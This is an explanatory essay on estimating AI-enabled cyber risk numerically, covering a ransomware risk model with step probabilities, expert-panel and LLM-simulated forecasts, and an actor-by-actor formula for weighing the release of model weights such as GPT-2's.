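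These percentages come from very few people. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts and got usable answers on the harder puzzles from five, three in one group and two in the other. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their answer each time. Several asked how well the company defended itself and how long the gang had, which the scenario did not specify.

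### The arithmetic of a ransomware attack

Later that year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) extended the method to whole attacks. Its nine models each match an actor on RAND's scale with a target and a method. At the lowest level, OC1, a lone amateur alters the payment details on a genuine invoice. At the highest, OC5, a leading state steals designs from a weapons manufacturer. Other models involve data thieves, ransomware gangs and state hackers who sabotage an electricity grid.

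Every model multiplies the number of actors, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split each attack into steps taken from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of hackers' methods. They assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step.

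Their most detailed example is a gang of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and also steals data so it can threaten a leak. The table gives the estimates without AI.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Breaking in through a flaw in a public-facing system | 60% |
| Running the gang's own code | 50% |
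| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering valuable files | 90% |
| Staying in contact with the gang's servers | 90% |
| Copying the files out | 85% |
| Locking the victim's systems | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

If AI raised each of the first three by ten percentage points, the overall chance would rise from 6.4% to about 10%.

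The number of gangs took more guesswork. The researchers started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use a developer's ransomware in return for a share of the takings, and assumed that 200 of these were gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40% of the 200 attack companies this small, that 40% of those both lock and steal data, and that 29% of the rest break in through software flaws. About ten gangs remain. With 200 attempts each per year and damage of about $0.8 million per success, the total is

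10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The researchers gave a plausible range of one to 40 gangs. Changing only that number moves the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

They also checked the model's result against outside data. By the model's estimates, each gang collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If every affiliate earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. This gives some support to the overall scale but not to each input, because half as many gangs with twice as many victims each would give the same total.

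### Where the experts disagreed

To estimate the effect of AI on this gang, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, of whom nine took part. The study used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 best guesses. For each guess, they also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value and rated their confidence, as a number, that the truth lay between them.

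The experts' probability estimates were fairly close together. Their estimates of the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the damage varied much more, and the spread grew as the assumed model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

Much of the disagreement about the number of gangs was over factors that no test of a model measures. Some experts said that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is getting accepted, not the technical work. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to skip the affiliate system and reuse old ransomware code, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Their opponents replied that newcomers lack the reputation for carrying out threats that leads victims to pay.

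Questioning nine people about one scenario took so much work that the researchers didn't repeat it for the other eight. Instead, they prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five kinds of security specialist. On the ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison of the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, the inputs with the least evidence behind them, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the simulated ones.

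The simulated experts estimated that AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for the lone amateur. AI didn't consistently help weaker actors more than stronger ones, or the reverse. This is only weak evidence against the Goldilocks zone, because the actor in each scenario commits a different crime against a different target.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the calculated risk fell. One reason was that the simulated experts expected current AI tools to slow such attackers down or mislead them. Another was an artifact of the calculation. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers used a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the values are 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between 5 and 15 but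 keeps the same best guess, the average drops to 10, which lowers the calculated risk by about a quarter.

### Adding up the actors

Each of SaferAI's models follows one kind of actor, but many kinds will have access to a published model. To estimate the harm a release adds, an analyst would have to make a calculation for each kind and add the results:

added harm = sum over actor types of (number of actors × chance of trying × gain from the release × harm if successful).

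The table shows this calculation using the invented gains for published weights from the earlier theory example. The other inputs are also invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| Actor | Number | Chance of trying | Gain from the weights | Harm if successful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 1 | 29 |
| Middle | 500 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 10 | 175 |
| Top | 10 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1,000 | 350 |
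| Total | | | | | 554 |

The top actors account for most of the harm even though each of them gains least. Their gain of 0.07 is the small difference between a 0.97 chance of success with the weights and a 0.90 chance of having an equivalent model anyway. If the second figure were 0.5, the gain would be 0.47, the top actors' product would rise from 350 to 2,350, and the total would be 2,554. An error of the same size about the middle actors would change the total much less. If their chance of having the model anyway were 0.5 instead of 0.1, their product would fall from 175 to 75.

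The total therefore depends on the tier that investigators observe least. For GPT-2, OpenAI had to assume that states could rebuild the model anyway, and that assumption keeps the total low in this calculation.

The top tier accounts for most of the total only because the example gives each of its successes a thousand times the harm of a prankster's. That might be reasonable for attacks on power grids, but a state that posts fake product reviews probably does no more damage than a fraud ring. If the top tier's harm per success were 10 instead of 1,000, its product would be 3.5, and the middle tier would account for most of the total.

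The formula also assumes that a release doesn't change how many people try. SaferAI's models allow for such a change, and Ovadya and Whittlestone's idea of an attention hazard suggests it could be large. Suppose publicity about the weights raises the low actors' chance of trying from 0.01 to 0.03. Before the release, 100 of them try and one succeeds. Afterwards, 300 try and 90 succeed. The release has added 89 units of harm, instead of the 29 it would have added if the number trying had stayed at 100.

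Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the model's dangerous abilities, which is nearly true when anyone can download the weights. For a model available only through a company's servers, they suggest multiplying the risk estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

### How good the experts are

No data yet link scores on a hacking test to a rise in real attacks, so nobody can say whether SaferAI's experts were right. The researchers could check only whether the experts' uncertainty was reasonable. An expert who disagrees with everybody else has some reason to give a wider range, so the researchers measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges tracked the distance of that expert's estimates from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some of the nine were about as certain when they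 disagreed with the others as when they agreed. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

Forecasts on related questions have a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry report that some expert forecasts of AI's progress on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, were well below what models had achieved by 2023. They also cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had a success rate below 50%.

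Experts have also overestimated what people would achieve with AI. Specialists and forecasters expected it to more than double novices' success rate in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, but it made no significant difference. On MATH, by contrast, forecasters underestimated the models. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that no simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would make such forecasts reliable.

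A larger panel would not help if it were asked about publication norms instead of what people can do with a model. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They ran the survey in September and October 2019, between the last two releases of GPT-2. Of those asked about each item, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority (59%) supported reviewing research for possible harms before publication.

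These figures measure what the researchers wanted shared, not who could use it. The survey did not ask how many criminals could work from a description of a method, or how many could run a set of weights. Only 17% of the people contacted responded, and some may have been more willing to share in their answers than in practice. At most, the survey is weak evidence about how likely another laboratory is to publish a similar model, which affects an actor's chance of getting such a model anyway.

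### Whether to put numbers on unknowns

The main argument against such calculations is that a number looks more certain than it is. A reader may remember $102 million and forget that the same scenario ranges from $10 million to $410 million when only the number of gangs changes. With AI of late 2025, the range from the simulated experts was about $9 million to $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

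The method also fits some risks badly because it estimates how AI changes a crime that already happens. If no unskilled hacker has ever attacked a uranium plant, the starting number is zero, and multiplying it by any factor still gives zero. The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond, and experts find it hard to judge rare disasters, which can account for much of the average damage.

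SaferAI's researchers point to nuclear power and aviation, which moved over several decades from describing risk to calculating it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still relies on expert estimates where it lacks data. The comparison supports the method of questioning experts better than it supports the resulting estimates. Engineers have failure records for valves and pumps, which, unlike attackers, do not change their behaviour to defeat a safety system.

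The best argument for numerical estimates is that they show where people disagree. In the pilot, "AI helps malware writers somewhat" would have hidden the gap between 33% and 60%. With the two figures written down, the experts could trace the gap to the question of how well criminal gangs use language models, which researchers can study. A trial with moderately skilled people would address that question more directly than another set of puzzles.

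Writing out the sum can also show which unknowns a particular decision depends on. In the invented example, suppose the laboratory has already published the paper and code, as OpenAI had when it was considering the larger versions of GPT-2. Going from the paper and code to the weights raised the chance of success by 0.25 for the low actor, 0.50 for the middle actor and 0.02 for the top actor. Publishing the weights as well therefore adds

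100 × 0.25 × 1 + 25 × 0.50 × 10 + 5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 25 + 125 + 100 = 250,

where 100, 25 and 5 are the numbers of actors who try. The top actors' chance of having the model without any publication, the figure that moved the total from 554 to 2,554, has dropped out. It matters for deciding whether to publish anything at all, but not for deciding whether to add the weights to a paper that is already public. The calculation still needs the top actors' gain of 0.02, and two percentage points are far too few for any expert panel to estimate reliably.
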